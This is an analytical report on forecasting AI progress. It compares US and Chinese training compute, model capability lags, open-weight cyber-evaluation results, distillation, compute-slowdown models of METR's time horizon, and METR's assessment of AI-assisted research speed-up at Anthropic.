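Some of Anthropic's growth also came from a competitor's compute. In 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data center with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. This would increase Anthropic's December 2025 capacity by a quarter and reduce SpaceXAI's by about half. Applying Anthropic's recent growth to every laboratory in a forecast would count the same chips twice.

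### China's slower growth

Epoch AI compared training compute in China and elsewhere using data up to 7 January 2025. It counted a model as Chinese if at least one of the organizations behind it was headquartered in mainland China. In each group, it kept only models that ranked in the top 10 by training compute when they were released, then narrowed these to language models. This left 49 Chinese models and 60 others. It fitted straight lines, lines with one change of slope, and lines with a sudden jump, and chose between them mainly by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC).

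Epoch AI's preferred fit for China has a breakpoint in October 2021, after which compute grew 2.9x a year. For the rest of the world, it preferred a single line with growth of 4.8x a year. At 2.9x a year, China would need about two years to reach the level that the rest of the world had in January 2025, which implies an 8.4-fold gap at that time.

But the statistical evidence for these lines over the alternatives is weak. When two fits had BIC scores within two points, Epoch AI used cross-validation to decide, and if that was also close, it chose the simpler fit. Choosing the lowest BIC every time gives 3.5x for China, after a jump in April 2021, and 4.3x elsewhere, after a break in December 2019. China would then need only about 1.5 years. The table extends both versions.

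| | Preferred fits | Lowest BIC |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in China | 2.9x | 3.5x |
| Growth elsewhere | 4.8x | 4.3x |
| Gap in January 2025 | 8.4-fold | 6.5-fold |
| Gap in January 2027, if both trends continue | 23-fold | 10-fold |
| Widening over three years | 4.5-fold | 1.9-fold |

If only the largest model at each date is counted, the rates are 3.1x and 4.2x, and the gap widens 2.5-fold in three years. China falls behind in all three versions, so the direction is fairly robust, but a policy that depends on the size of the gap in 2028 would be very different under each.

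If compute outside China grows 4.8x a year, China was about 1.4 years behind in January 2025. China needs two years to reach the level others had then because its compute grows more slowly. Its lag therefore lengthens over time, which a forecast that assumes a constant lag would miss.

The United States first imposed broad controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, so they can't explain a slowdown that began at the October 2021 breakpoint. The estimated date of the breakpoint is uncertain, however, and the controls may have kept growth slow once they took effect.

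Blablová and Rahman (2025) report in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that over 90% of 130 notable Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western hardware. By their account, about a million Nvidia chips reached China legally in 2024, mostly versions that Nvidia had weakened to comply with US export controls, while Huawei made a reported 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips. In April 2025, Washington began to require a license for Nvidia's H20, which stopped deliveries. In July, Nvidia said it would get the licenses. A trend fitted to Chinese training compute thus depends on export decisions that Washington can reverse within three months.

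Domestic chips could make China less dependent on those decisions, but only slowly. Huawei aimed to produce 400,000 Ascend 910B and 910C chips in 2025. Based on 16-bit speed, they would equal 150,000 to 300,000 H100s, at most about a sixth of what OpenAI alone was using at the end of the year. Fewer than half of the chips made by SMIC, Huawei's main manufacturer, worked, compared with 90% at Taiwan's TSMC. Developers also complained that Huawei's software often crashed, and many used its chips to run models but kept their Nvidia chips for training. Blablová and Rahman expected China to remain at a substantial disadvantage for at least the rest of the decade, unless export controls eroded or Beijing solved several technical problems very quickly.

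Spending data for two Chinese companies support the same conclusion. OpenAI's 2024 research compute budget was 35 times MiniMax's and 23 times Z.ai's for the roughly comparable periods above. However, MiniMax and Z.ai are smaller than Alibaba and ByteDance, so their budgets are weak evidence of what the leading Chinese laboratories spend.

The comparison has become harder to update since January 2025, partly because American data are missing. Epoch AI already had to infer the compute of 11 important models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from their benchmark scores. This hardly changed its results at the time, but for 2026 an analyst would have to infer the compute of nearly every American frontier model. Estimates of chips in use don't fill the gap, since Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) has so far covered only American developers.

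### Where the supercomputers are

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) compares countries using data on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025. The United States had about 75% of the systems' total computing performance and China had 15%. The dataset covers only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, but Pilz and colleagues consider the overall distribution broadly representative.

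The shares are sensitive to that assumption. If the dataset captures Chinese systems only half as completely as others, China's true share is 26% and the US share is 65%. The United States would then have 2.5 times China's capacity instead of five times. Uneven coverage can also distort growth rates. If Chinese owners became more secretive over the period, China's measured growth would be too low.

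The share of computing capacity located in a country also differs from the share its companies use, because companies can rent chips abroad. A Chinese developer that trains a model in a foreign data center adds to China's training compute but not to the capacity located in China.

The leading systems of private companies became 2.7x faster each year, while those of governments and universities became 1.9x faster. Companies' share of total performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. A national trend that combines the two groups would speed up as companies' share grew, even if neither group's growth rate changed.

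### How many models will pass legal thresholds

Lawmakers who set a compute threshold need to know how many models it will cover. That number depends on the record for training compute and on how far other models fall below it. If the record grows 5x a year, a threshold equal to this year's record will be a fifth of next year's record and a 25th of the one after that. If five new models each year come within a factor of five of the record, and 15 within a factor of 25, the number of new models at or above the threshold will rise from one this year to five next year and 15 the year after.

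Epoch AI used this principle to build a forecast from projected investment and the distribution of compute across models. Its median projection is 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's law, by 2026 and over 200 by 2030. Such growth has some precedent. Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models* counted 11 models above 10^23 FLOP in 2020, when GPT-3 set the record at three times that level, and 81 in 2024.

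These counts can keep rising even if the record stops growing. In the example, if the record stops growing in the third year, 15 new models still exceed the threshold every year, and more do if followers catch up. The flat record since Grok 4 is therefore no reason to expect the law to cover few models.

Checking the forecast for 2026 is difficult because most of the models it concerns are closed. To find models above the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI searches for those that score at least as well as the weakest models known to exceed it. It then estimates their compute, using indirect evidence where developers disclose too little. As training becomes more efficient, a smaller model can reach the same score, so this search will find more and more models that used less than 10^25 FLOP. GPT-5 shows that forecasters also can't assume a new flagship model will use more compute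 than the last.

### Chips, power and money

The combined compute of AI laboratories cannot grow faster than the world's supply of chips for long. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI's capacity grew about 4x a year, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15% to 20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of that year. If their share is 20% and their compute keeps quadrupling each year while the world's triples, their share will double in about 2.5 years and reach roughly 80% in five. After that, their growth would have to slow toward the world's rate, or the world's rate would have to rise.

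Making the world's AI compute grow faster would be expensive. AI companies and their suppliers were already heading for $1 trillion a year in capital spending in 2026, and the largest cloud companies had been raising theirs by about 70% a year. Sustaining 4x annual growth in total compute would require more than doubling that spending every year, even with better chips. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

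Chip production was still accelerating in 2026. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI. That was about 65% more than in the second quarter, and because the newer chips were more powerful, the total computing capacity shipped doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. One quarter's growth is a poor basis for estimating a yearly rate, especially when a new generation of chips has just arrived.

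Pilz and colleagues thought power was probably the tightest limit on the growth of the leading supercomputer. Its performance had grown 2.5x a year, the cost of its hardware 1.9x and its power needs 2.0x. Extending these trends to June 2030 gives a system with two million chips, $200 billion of hardware and a power demand of 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. They considered the chips and the money attainable but pointed out that no existing industrial site uses that much power. Developers could avoid the problem by spreading a training run over several sites.

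So far, the trend has held up well. The leading system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips and used 300 megawatts. Growth at these rates would bring the leading system to about 0.9 gigawatts and the equivalent of 870,000 H100s by the autumn of 2026. Epoch AI's estimates for New Carlisle are 1.1 gigawatts and the equivalent of 700,000 H100s, although Epoch AI measures performance at 8-bit precision and Pilz and colleagues used 16-bit.

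Evidence on whether financing will limit compute growth is mixed. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a 1-gigawatt data center at $38 billion, so a 9-gigawatt site would cost about $340 billion at today's prices. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. From then on, they would have to borrow, draw on savings or sell shares to keep expanding at that pace. Yet Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026), a study of Anthropic's expansion, concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to frontier compute growth.

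Growth could also slow before any of these limits is reached. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that each tenfold increase in scale lengthens the time between starting a project and selling the result. Investors who are unsure of the returns will wait to see how one generation of models sells before they pay for the next, and each wait will be longer. Growth would then decline gradually, so a breakpoint search could not place the change at a single date.

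## Capability growth at leaders and followers

According to Epoch AI, American developers made every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) between 2023 and the end of 2025, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. Chinese models have stayed closer to the frontier than they would have if capability depended only on training compute. In January 2025, China's largest training runs were about 1.4 years behind those elsewhere, and their compute was growing more slowly, which on its own would have put Chinese models further behind every year.

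### Backward-looking and forward-looking gaps

The backward-looking gap is the time between the release of a follower's model and the earliest date on which one of the leader's models scored at least as high. By this measure, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) put GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, 3.4 months behind in June 2026, because GPT-5.4 had reached its score that much earlier.

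The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present score. If both sides improve steadily, the two gaps are

backward gap = distance in points / leader's slope

forward gap = distance in points / follower's slope

A follower that trails by 7 points is six months behind a leader that gains 14 points a year. But if the follower gains only 10 points a year, it will need more than eight months to reach the leader's current score.

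Most published lags are backward-looking, but decisions based on them often depend on the forward gap. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argues that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over China. That argument depends on the forward gap, which is how long China would need to reach today's American level.

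A model's forward gap can be measured only after a follower has matched it. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 matched several of its benchmark results on 20 January 2025. Those 4.3 months are the forward gap for o1-preview and the backward gap for R1. *How far behind are open models*, a forum post that compares open-weight and closed models, assigns each gap to the follower's release date. Assigning it to the leader's date would bias the latest figures downward, because the leader's newest models have a measurable forward gap only if a follower matched them quickly.

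### Why releases in steps make the gap jump

Developers release a new model every few weeks or months, so scores rise in steps. In Epoch AI's tables, o1 set a record of 142.7 points on 17 December 2024, and R1 scored 139.3 a month later. Since o1 was the first model at or above R1's score, R1's backward gap was 34 days. No Chinese model in the tables reached o1's score for the next six months, so the gap grew by one day each day, to 7.2 months on 24 July 2025. The next day, Alibaba released Qwen3 Thinking, which scored 145.3. The first American model above that score was o3, released in April, so the gap fell to 3.3 months.

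The choice of comparison model matters as much. R1 scored between o1-mini, from September 2024, and o1. Measured from o1-mini, it was 4.3 months behind instead of 1.1. Measuring the time from each American record to the first Chinese model that matched it gives delays of 4.3 months for o1-mini, 7.2 for o1 and 3.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The minimum and average of these delays are close to those Epoch AI reports, so it probably uses a similar method.

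The gap also jumps when the leader releases a model. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) gives it a preliminary ECI of 155.5 (90% interval 153.9 to 158.2). GPT-5.6 Sol, released a week earlier, scores 162. The American frontier has gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, according to Epoch AI, so the 6.5-point gap equals 5.6 months of American progress. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that GPT-6 Astra led with 166 points by mid-September. Kimi K3 was then 10.5 points, or nine months, behind. Over about the same period, Kimi K3 fell from third to ninth on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a weighted average of benchmarks, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

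Fitting separate trend lines to American and Chinese models and measuring the time between the lines makes the gap less sensitive to release dates. scaling01 used this method and got a backward gap of 6.1 months for Kimi K3, compared with 4.4 to 5.3 months from the nearest American models below and above it. However, trend lines also smooth over real changes, and one model isn't enough to tell whether Kimi K3 was the start of a faster Chinese trend.

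### Open-weight models and hacking skills

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, yet the open-weight lag on ECI is only about half of China's. Epoch AI put the open-weight lag at three months on average in October 2025 and at four months for January to May 2026. The difference between the two lags comes at least partly from the early years. When *How far behind are open models* repeated its analysis with only Chinese open-weight models, the gap barely changed for the period since July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1, but it was notably larger before that. American open-weight models thus kept the open-weight lag short while China was far behind, and China's average still includes that period.

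Epoch AI also reports the open-weight lag in points, which implies a longer delay than its estimate in months. The average gap since January 2026 was 8 points, which the frontier would take seven months to cover at 14 points a year, but the lag measured in time was four months. This could be because the frontier advances in steps. The lag in months is counted from the first closed model that matched or exceeded the follower's score. That model is usually somewhat better than the follower, which makes the lag look short. The gap in points is measured to the newest record. Point gaps also change between editions of the index. In October 2025, Epoch AI compared an average gap of 7 points to the one between o3 and GPT-5, but its table from that December puts those two models only 3.2 points apart.

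Lags in hacking skills have received special attention because defenders can use the time to fix weaknesses before anyone can download an equally capable model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured this lag in its July 2026 study *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI concluded that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

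That range describes the best open-weight model. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but it did worse on the network attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not at the frontier even when it came out. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such tests and can't tell whether a model got stuck for lack of hacking skill or long-term planning.

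Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but worse than the strongest American models in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, it completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, the strongest American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

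In the most recent measurement, from October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of 6 to 7 months in cyber capabilities for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on that measure. It also lists a lag of about 7 months for open-weight models on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports much better figures from Z.ai itself, with GLM-5.3 scoring 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

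### Longer lags on held-out and agentic tests

Such differences between developers' results and independent ones are common. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind the best American ones. In November, it found the same of Kimi K2 Thinking, then the most capable Chinese model. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged by about eight months. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, V4 Pro was about as good as American models that were two months old. On benchmarks CAISI chose before seeing the results, it was closest to GPT-5, released in August 2025.

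CAISI's method resembles the one behind ECI. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI then rescales ability so that 400 points equal a tenfold increase in the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, released the same month, scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by 14, so GPT-5.5 would succeed 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. A lag of eight months can therefore make a large difference in reliability.

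In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar in hacking to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The comparison depends heavily on the choice of test, as the individual scores (in percent) show.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025, public) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100 | 99.5 |
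| Science questions (GPQA Diamond, public) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified, public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, private) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Exploiting software flaws (ExploitBench, public) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by 6 points on the public software test and by 36 on the private one, PortBench. Z.ai may have trained its model for the public test, but the gap may also be wider on PortBench because it is a different kind of task and its top scores are further from the maximum. The gap is also large on ExploitBench, which is public but requires a long series of actions. The mathematics and science tests are of little use for measuring the lag because every model scores close to the maximum.

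*How far behind are open models* covers 17 benchmarks and records about 110 cases in which an open-weight model first reached a score that a closed model had reached earlier. The lag is currently 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Both lags were shortest around January 2025, when R1 came out, and have grown since. The post suggests that developers of open-weight models train for public tests or fail to remove all the test questions from their training data, and that the lag on real work is likely to be even longer.

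Some of this difference could come from the testing. Evaluators often run Chinese models on other companies' servers to protect private questions, and technical faults there can lower the scores. CAISI avoided this by running V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on chips it rented and checking that it could reproduce some of the developers' results. Both models still did much worse than Claude Opus 4.6 on PortBench, so faulty servers are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

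A small gap in scores can also correspond to a long lag in time. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports an October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence analysis in which the gap on LiveBench, a public benchmark, shrank from 15% early in the year to 3%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and the best Anthropic model 83.4. The lag in months depends on when American models first passed 81.1, which can't be determined from the percentage.

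Kimi K3 had a similar effect on estimates of the lag. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 put it less than two months behind, compared with about five months on ECI. More than half of the Artificial Analysis index consists of agentic and short programming tasks. When extended, the trends on that index showed Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027, while the trends on ECI never crossed.

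Since then, the gap between the two sides has widened on the Artificial Analysis index as well. In late November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. In June, Fable 5 led with 60 and the best Chinese model, GLM-5.2, had 51. Artificial Analysis changed its method in the meantime, which explains how the best Chinese score could fall while the models improved. It is unclear how much of the wider gap comes from the new method.

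### How followers keep up with less compute

Even a lag of eight months is shorter than one would expect from the compute figures. In January 2025, China's largest training runs used 8.4 times less compute than the leaders' largest runs. Training compute outside China grew 4.8x a year, so the leaders' largest runs had used about 2.5 times less compute seven months earlier. If the average lag of seven months applied in January 2025, Chinese developers matched the leaders' seven-month-old models with about 30% of the compute those models had needed.

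Training compute is only a rough guide to capability, however, even among American companies. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about 120 times as much compute as Kimi K2 Thinking (4.2×10^24 FLOP), but its ECI was only 2.4 points higher. GPT-5 used about an eighth of Grok 4's compute and scored higher than both. Epoch AI labels its compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, but they seem unlikely to be wrong by enough to restore a close relationship between compute and score.

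Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how a company with a tenth of a rival's compute might compensate. Its best-supported answer is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. When DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen2.5 models on R1's answers, they reached a given score with several times less pretraining compute on science questions and at least hundreds of times less on mathematics. These gains are on single benchmarks. Epoch AI also cites Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size across a broader set of skills with a sixth of the training data. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training, so it contributed at most a factor of six.

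Distillation takes little data. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distill R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from its use of Claude. But copies much smaller than the original model lose a lot of its capability. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, while its 32-billion-parameter copy scored 62.1% and its smallest copy scored 33.8%. A developer also still needs to do its own reinforcement learning to get strong reasoning across many kinds of task. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can shrink a tenfold compute disadvantage by a factor of several, but not eliminate it. That would be enough to account for the 30% in the calculation above.

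It is harder to say how much Chinese companies gain from distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and on 8 September 2026 the FBI and two other US agencies said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from American models, as The Korea Times reports. Several Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on distillation. According to scaling01, Chinese scores on the Artificial Analysis index have risen faster than American ones since about August to October 2025. This might mark the start of large-scale distillation, but scaling01 doesn't consider it a good estimate.

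Followers also need less research because they know what works. Several developers released reasoning models within months of o1, in some cases using several times less compute. Epoch AI estimates that R1 used 4×10^24 FLOP and o1, very roughly, ten times that. In biology, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months, although the company had published little about it at the time. The advantage from copying is limited because a new training run may take three months, during which the leader advances, and leaders can adopt methods that DeepSeek and others publish. Copying is therefore a better explanation for how followers repeat a breakthrough with fewer resources than for a lasting advantage in efficiency.

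The leaders seem to have an advantage in talent. Qian cites research showing that, of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff, and Qian estimates that Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones. Some prominent researchers have returned to China, including Moonshot's chief executive, but there is little sign of a general return that would explain the short lag.

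The measured lag is short partly because benchmark optimization makes followers look closer on public tests. The difference of about four months between public and private benchmarks gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. Release policies also make the lag look shorter. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that American companies take months to release a finished model, while Chinese companies keep improving theirs during that time. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, and measuring from that date instead of the announcement would make the lag six weeks longer.

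The relevant compute gap may also not have grown much. In the same newsletter, Epoch AI guesses that total compute budgets, of which training runs are only a part, have kept roughly the same ratio, though it says it has too little data to check this. If the ratio has held, one would expect a constant lag. Epoch AI considers the compute gap unlikely to narrow much over the next two to three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of expanding Chinese chip production, and thinks the American construction boom could widen it.

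Two restrictions on Chinese companies tightened at about the same time in late 2026, which makes it harder to use the events of that period to separate these explanations. Washington tightened the rules for Chinese companies that rent chips in other Asian countries, and Z.ai reportedly delayed its releases as a result. Anthropic strengthened its defenses against distillation in October, and DeepSeek is reportedly struggling with such measures. Tom's Hardware suggests that the lag, now three to six months, could grow to as much as nine, but doesn't explain how it arrived at that figure. If the lag does grow, it will be hard to tell which restriction was responsible.

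### Predicting a follower from the leader's score

Suppose that a forecaster at the end of December 2025 wanted to predict the best Chinese ECI score on 16 July 2026, the day Kimi K3 came out. The American record was 154.0, set by Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November. The Chinese record was 145.3, up from R1's 139.3 in January. The forecaster could carry over the average lag or the leader's slope, or extend China's own growth. (Epoch AI calculated the slope of 14 points with later data.)

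| Carried over from the United States | Calculation | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; China keeps its 2025 growth of 6.3 points a year | 145.3 + 6.3 × 0.54 | 148.7 |
| The leader's slope, 14 points a year | 145.3 + 14 × 0.54 | 152.8 |
| The seven-month lag | American record on 16 December 2025 | 154.0 |

Kimi K3's preliminary score was 155.5. The lag forecast was the most accurate, and the forecast from China's own growth was the least accurate because no Chinese model had meaningfully improved on the record since July 2025. The lag forecast predicted that a Chinese model would match Gemini 3 Pro on 18 June 2026, and Kimi K3 matched it four weeks after that date.

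The result depends somewhat on the date used. On 15 July, the best Chinese model that CAISI had tested was GLM-5.2, which it judged similar to GPT-5.2. Measured against GPT-5.2's ECI of 152.0, the lag forecast would have been about 2 points too high instead of 1.5 points too low, and the slope forecast would have been closer. Kimi K3's score also comes from scaling01's own calculation, which used a later edition of the data, and the lower end of the score's interval is just below Gemini 3 Pro's score.

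Two of CAISI's comparisons further test the seven-month lag. Adding seven months to GPT-5's release date gives 7 March 2026, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI found about equal to it, came out on 24 April. For GPT-5.2, the forecast is 11 July, and GLM-5.2, the model CAISI compared with it, came out on 16 June. Errors of between three and a half and seven weeks are small compared with the historical range of four to 14 months. But CAISI did not test every Chinese model, so an earlier one may have reached these levels first, and three checks within half a year are weak evidence of how the forecast will perform when conditions next change. The forecast did worse for o3, which a Chinese model should have matched by mid-November 2025, because none in Epoch AI's table had done so by mid-December.

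The average lag is probably a better guide than the catch-up equation described earlier, in which the gap shrinks toward zero. A follower that learns from the leader's published models has to wait for them to come out and then train its own, so some delay always remains. For the same reason, extrapolating from the average lag could fail if the leaders stop releasing their best models widely.

The two approaches give different dates for when a Chinese model will match Claude Mythos Preview, which was announced on 7 April 2026 and has an ECI of 161 by scaling01's estimate. The seven-month lag predicted a match by 7 November 2026, whereas extending the Chinese trend gives 7 March 2027, with a 90% range from late December to mid-June. GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 was reported in mid-September, so the same lag gives a match in April 2027, and the historical range of four to 14 months gives one between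 January and November 2027. To reach 166 by April, Kimi K3's successors would have to gain 14 points a year, which is the American frontier's rate and close to the 13.8 that scaling01 estimates for Moonshot. AISI warns that the lag it measured in hacking does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

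## When the causes of growth change: slower compute, AI-assisted research and pauses

The forecasts so far extend a measured rate or lag without asking what produces it. AI models improve partly because laboratories train them with more compute and partly because better algorithms, data and training methods get more out of each operation. Forecasters usually lump everything in the second group together as algorithmic progress. The growth rate of capability is then a weighted sum:

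g_Y = κ_C·g_C + κ_A·g_A

Here g_Y, g_C and g_A are the yearly growth rates of capability, training compute and algorithmic efficiency, in natural logarithms, so growth of 4x a year is a rate of 1.39. The coefficients κ set how much each cause contributes.

If compute and algorithms have both always grown at constant rates, capability follows a straight line on a logarithmic chart, and past data can't show how much each contributed. A forecaster who credits compute with all of the growth and one who credits it with a quarter will fit the line equally well. Their forecasts will differ only once compute growth changes, and extrapolating the line will then no longer be reliable.

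### From compute to time horizon

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what slower compute growth would do to METR's time horizon. They assume that the horizon Y depends on effective compute, so doubling algorithmic efficiency A is worth as much as doubling training compute C:

Y = F(A·C)

Better algorithms, in turn, come from experiments:

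dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

E is the compute spent on experiments, λ sets how strongly research responds to it, and β sets how much harder ideas become to find as algorithms improve.

Taking logarithms of the horizon equation and differentiating gives

g_Y = γ·(g_C + g_A)

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises with 1% more training compute. Dividing the research equation by A shows that g_A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. It can stay constant only if the top and bottom of this fraction grow equally fast, which means that g_A = (λ/β)·g_E. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that algorithmic progress gets halfway to this steady rate within months.

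They also assume that training and experiments each keep a fixed share of the compute used for research and development, R. Both then grow at the rate g_R, and substitution gives

g_Y = γ·(1 + λ/β)·g_R

The horizon and OpenAI's research compute both grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025, so γ must have been constant too. If γ remains constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the horizon's growth rate.

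Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454, so ten times more training compute with the same algorithms makes the horizon 2.8 times longer. They estimate algorithmic progress at 3.5x a year, with a 95% interval from 1.9x to 37x. If training compute also grows 4x a year, effective compute grows 14x a year and the horizon 3.3x, which matches METR's seven-month doubling time since 2019. The table shows what could happen if growth in training compute fell to 2x a year.

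| Training compute | Algorithms | Time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x a year | 3.5x a year | 3.3x a year | 211 days |
| 2x | 1.9x (slow down in proportion) | 1.8x | 422 days |
| 2x | 3.5x (unaffected) | 2.4x | 286 days |
| 2x | 7x (compensate fully) | 3.3x | 211 days |

The model predicts a doubling time of 422 days. If faster algorithmic progress fully compensated for slower compute growth, the horizon would stay on its old trend even though both of its causes had changed.

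### The evidence from Llama and Qwen

Whitfill and colleagues checked whether γ is constant by comparing models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models in a family share algorithms but differ in training compute, so if γ is constant, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, at the same slope in both families. They estimated horizons from benchmark scores, except for the Llama models they ran on METR's tasks, which they did less carefully than METR usually does.

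The data covered about four orders of magnitude of compute. After allowing each combination of model family and benchmark its own level, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation. The largest models fell below the line, perhaps because Meta trained every Llama 3.1 model on the same text regardless of model size, which is not the most efficient use of compute. Replacing actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same training result raised the share explained to 95%. A curve that flattens at the top explained 97%.

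This is reasonable evidence for the effect of compute on capability, though from only two families. It provides no evidence about the effect of compute on research, because algorithms are the same within a family. The difference between doubling times of 286 and 422 days therefore rests entirely on the assumption that algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute.

More recent data also fit the model poorly. The horizon has grown faster since reasoning models arrived, but there is no sign that growth in training compute sped up to match. This pattern is inconsistent with a fixed ratio between the two growth rates.

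### The projected delays

Whitfill and colleagues based future compute on OpenAI's own spending projections, which The Information reported in September 2025. Under those projections, OpenAI's compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. Whitfill and colleagues assume that the 2029–2030 growth rate continues after 2030, when the projections end. Compared with the simple trend, this delays the projected arrival of a one-month horizon at 50% success from 2029 to 2033, and of one at 80% success by seven years.

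A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the growth they require comes after it begins. If the growth rate halves at the start of 2028, a milestone due in early 2029 slips by one year, and one due in early 2032 slips by four. The flattening curve lengthens the delays further, so a one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two.

The near-term dates in these projections already look too late. If a seven-month doubling time leads to a one-month horizon in 2029, it gives a one-week horizon two doublings, or 14 months, earlier, in late 2027 at the earliest. Recent models reportedly reached about a working week by November 2026. A later slowdown could still cause delays this long, but it would start from a longer horizon.

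The model also excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI research fast enough to sustain the acceleration without more compute. Compute is the only input to research in the main version, so AI systems that get better at research can't speed up progress. Including human researchers as an input changes the result only slightly. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6x a year, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But AI assistance could increase effective research labor much faster than hiring does.

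### METR's study of Anthropic

The best evidence on AI assistance comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR had access to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

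The study gives two estimates of how much progress has sped up. The 1.9-fold speed-up since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) refers only to scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of ECI. METR's overall estimate also draws on interviews and other internal data. METR concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3.

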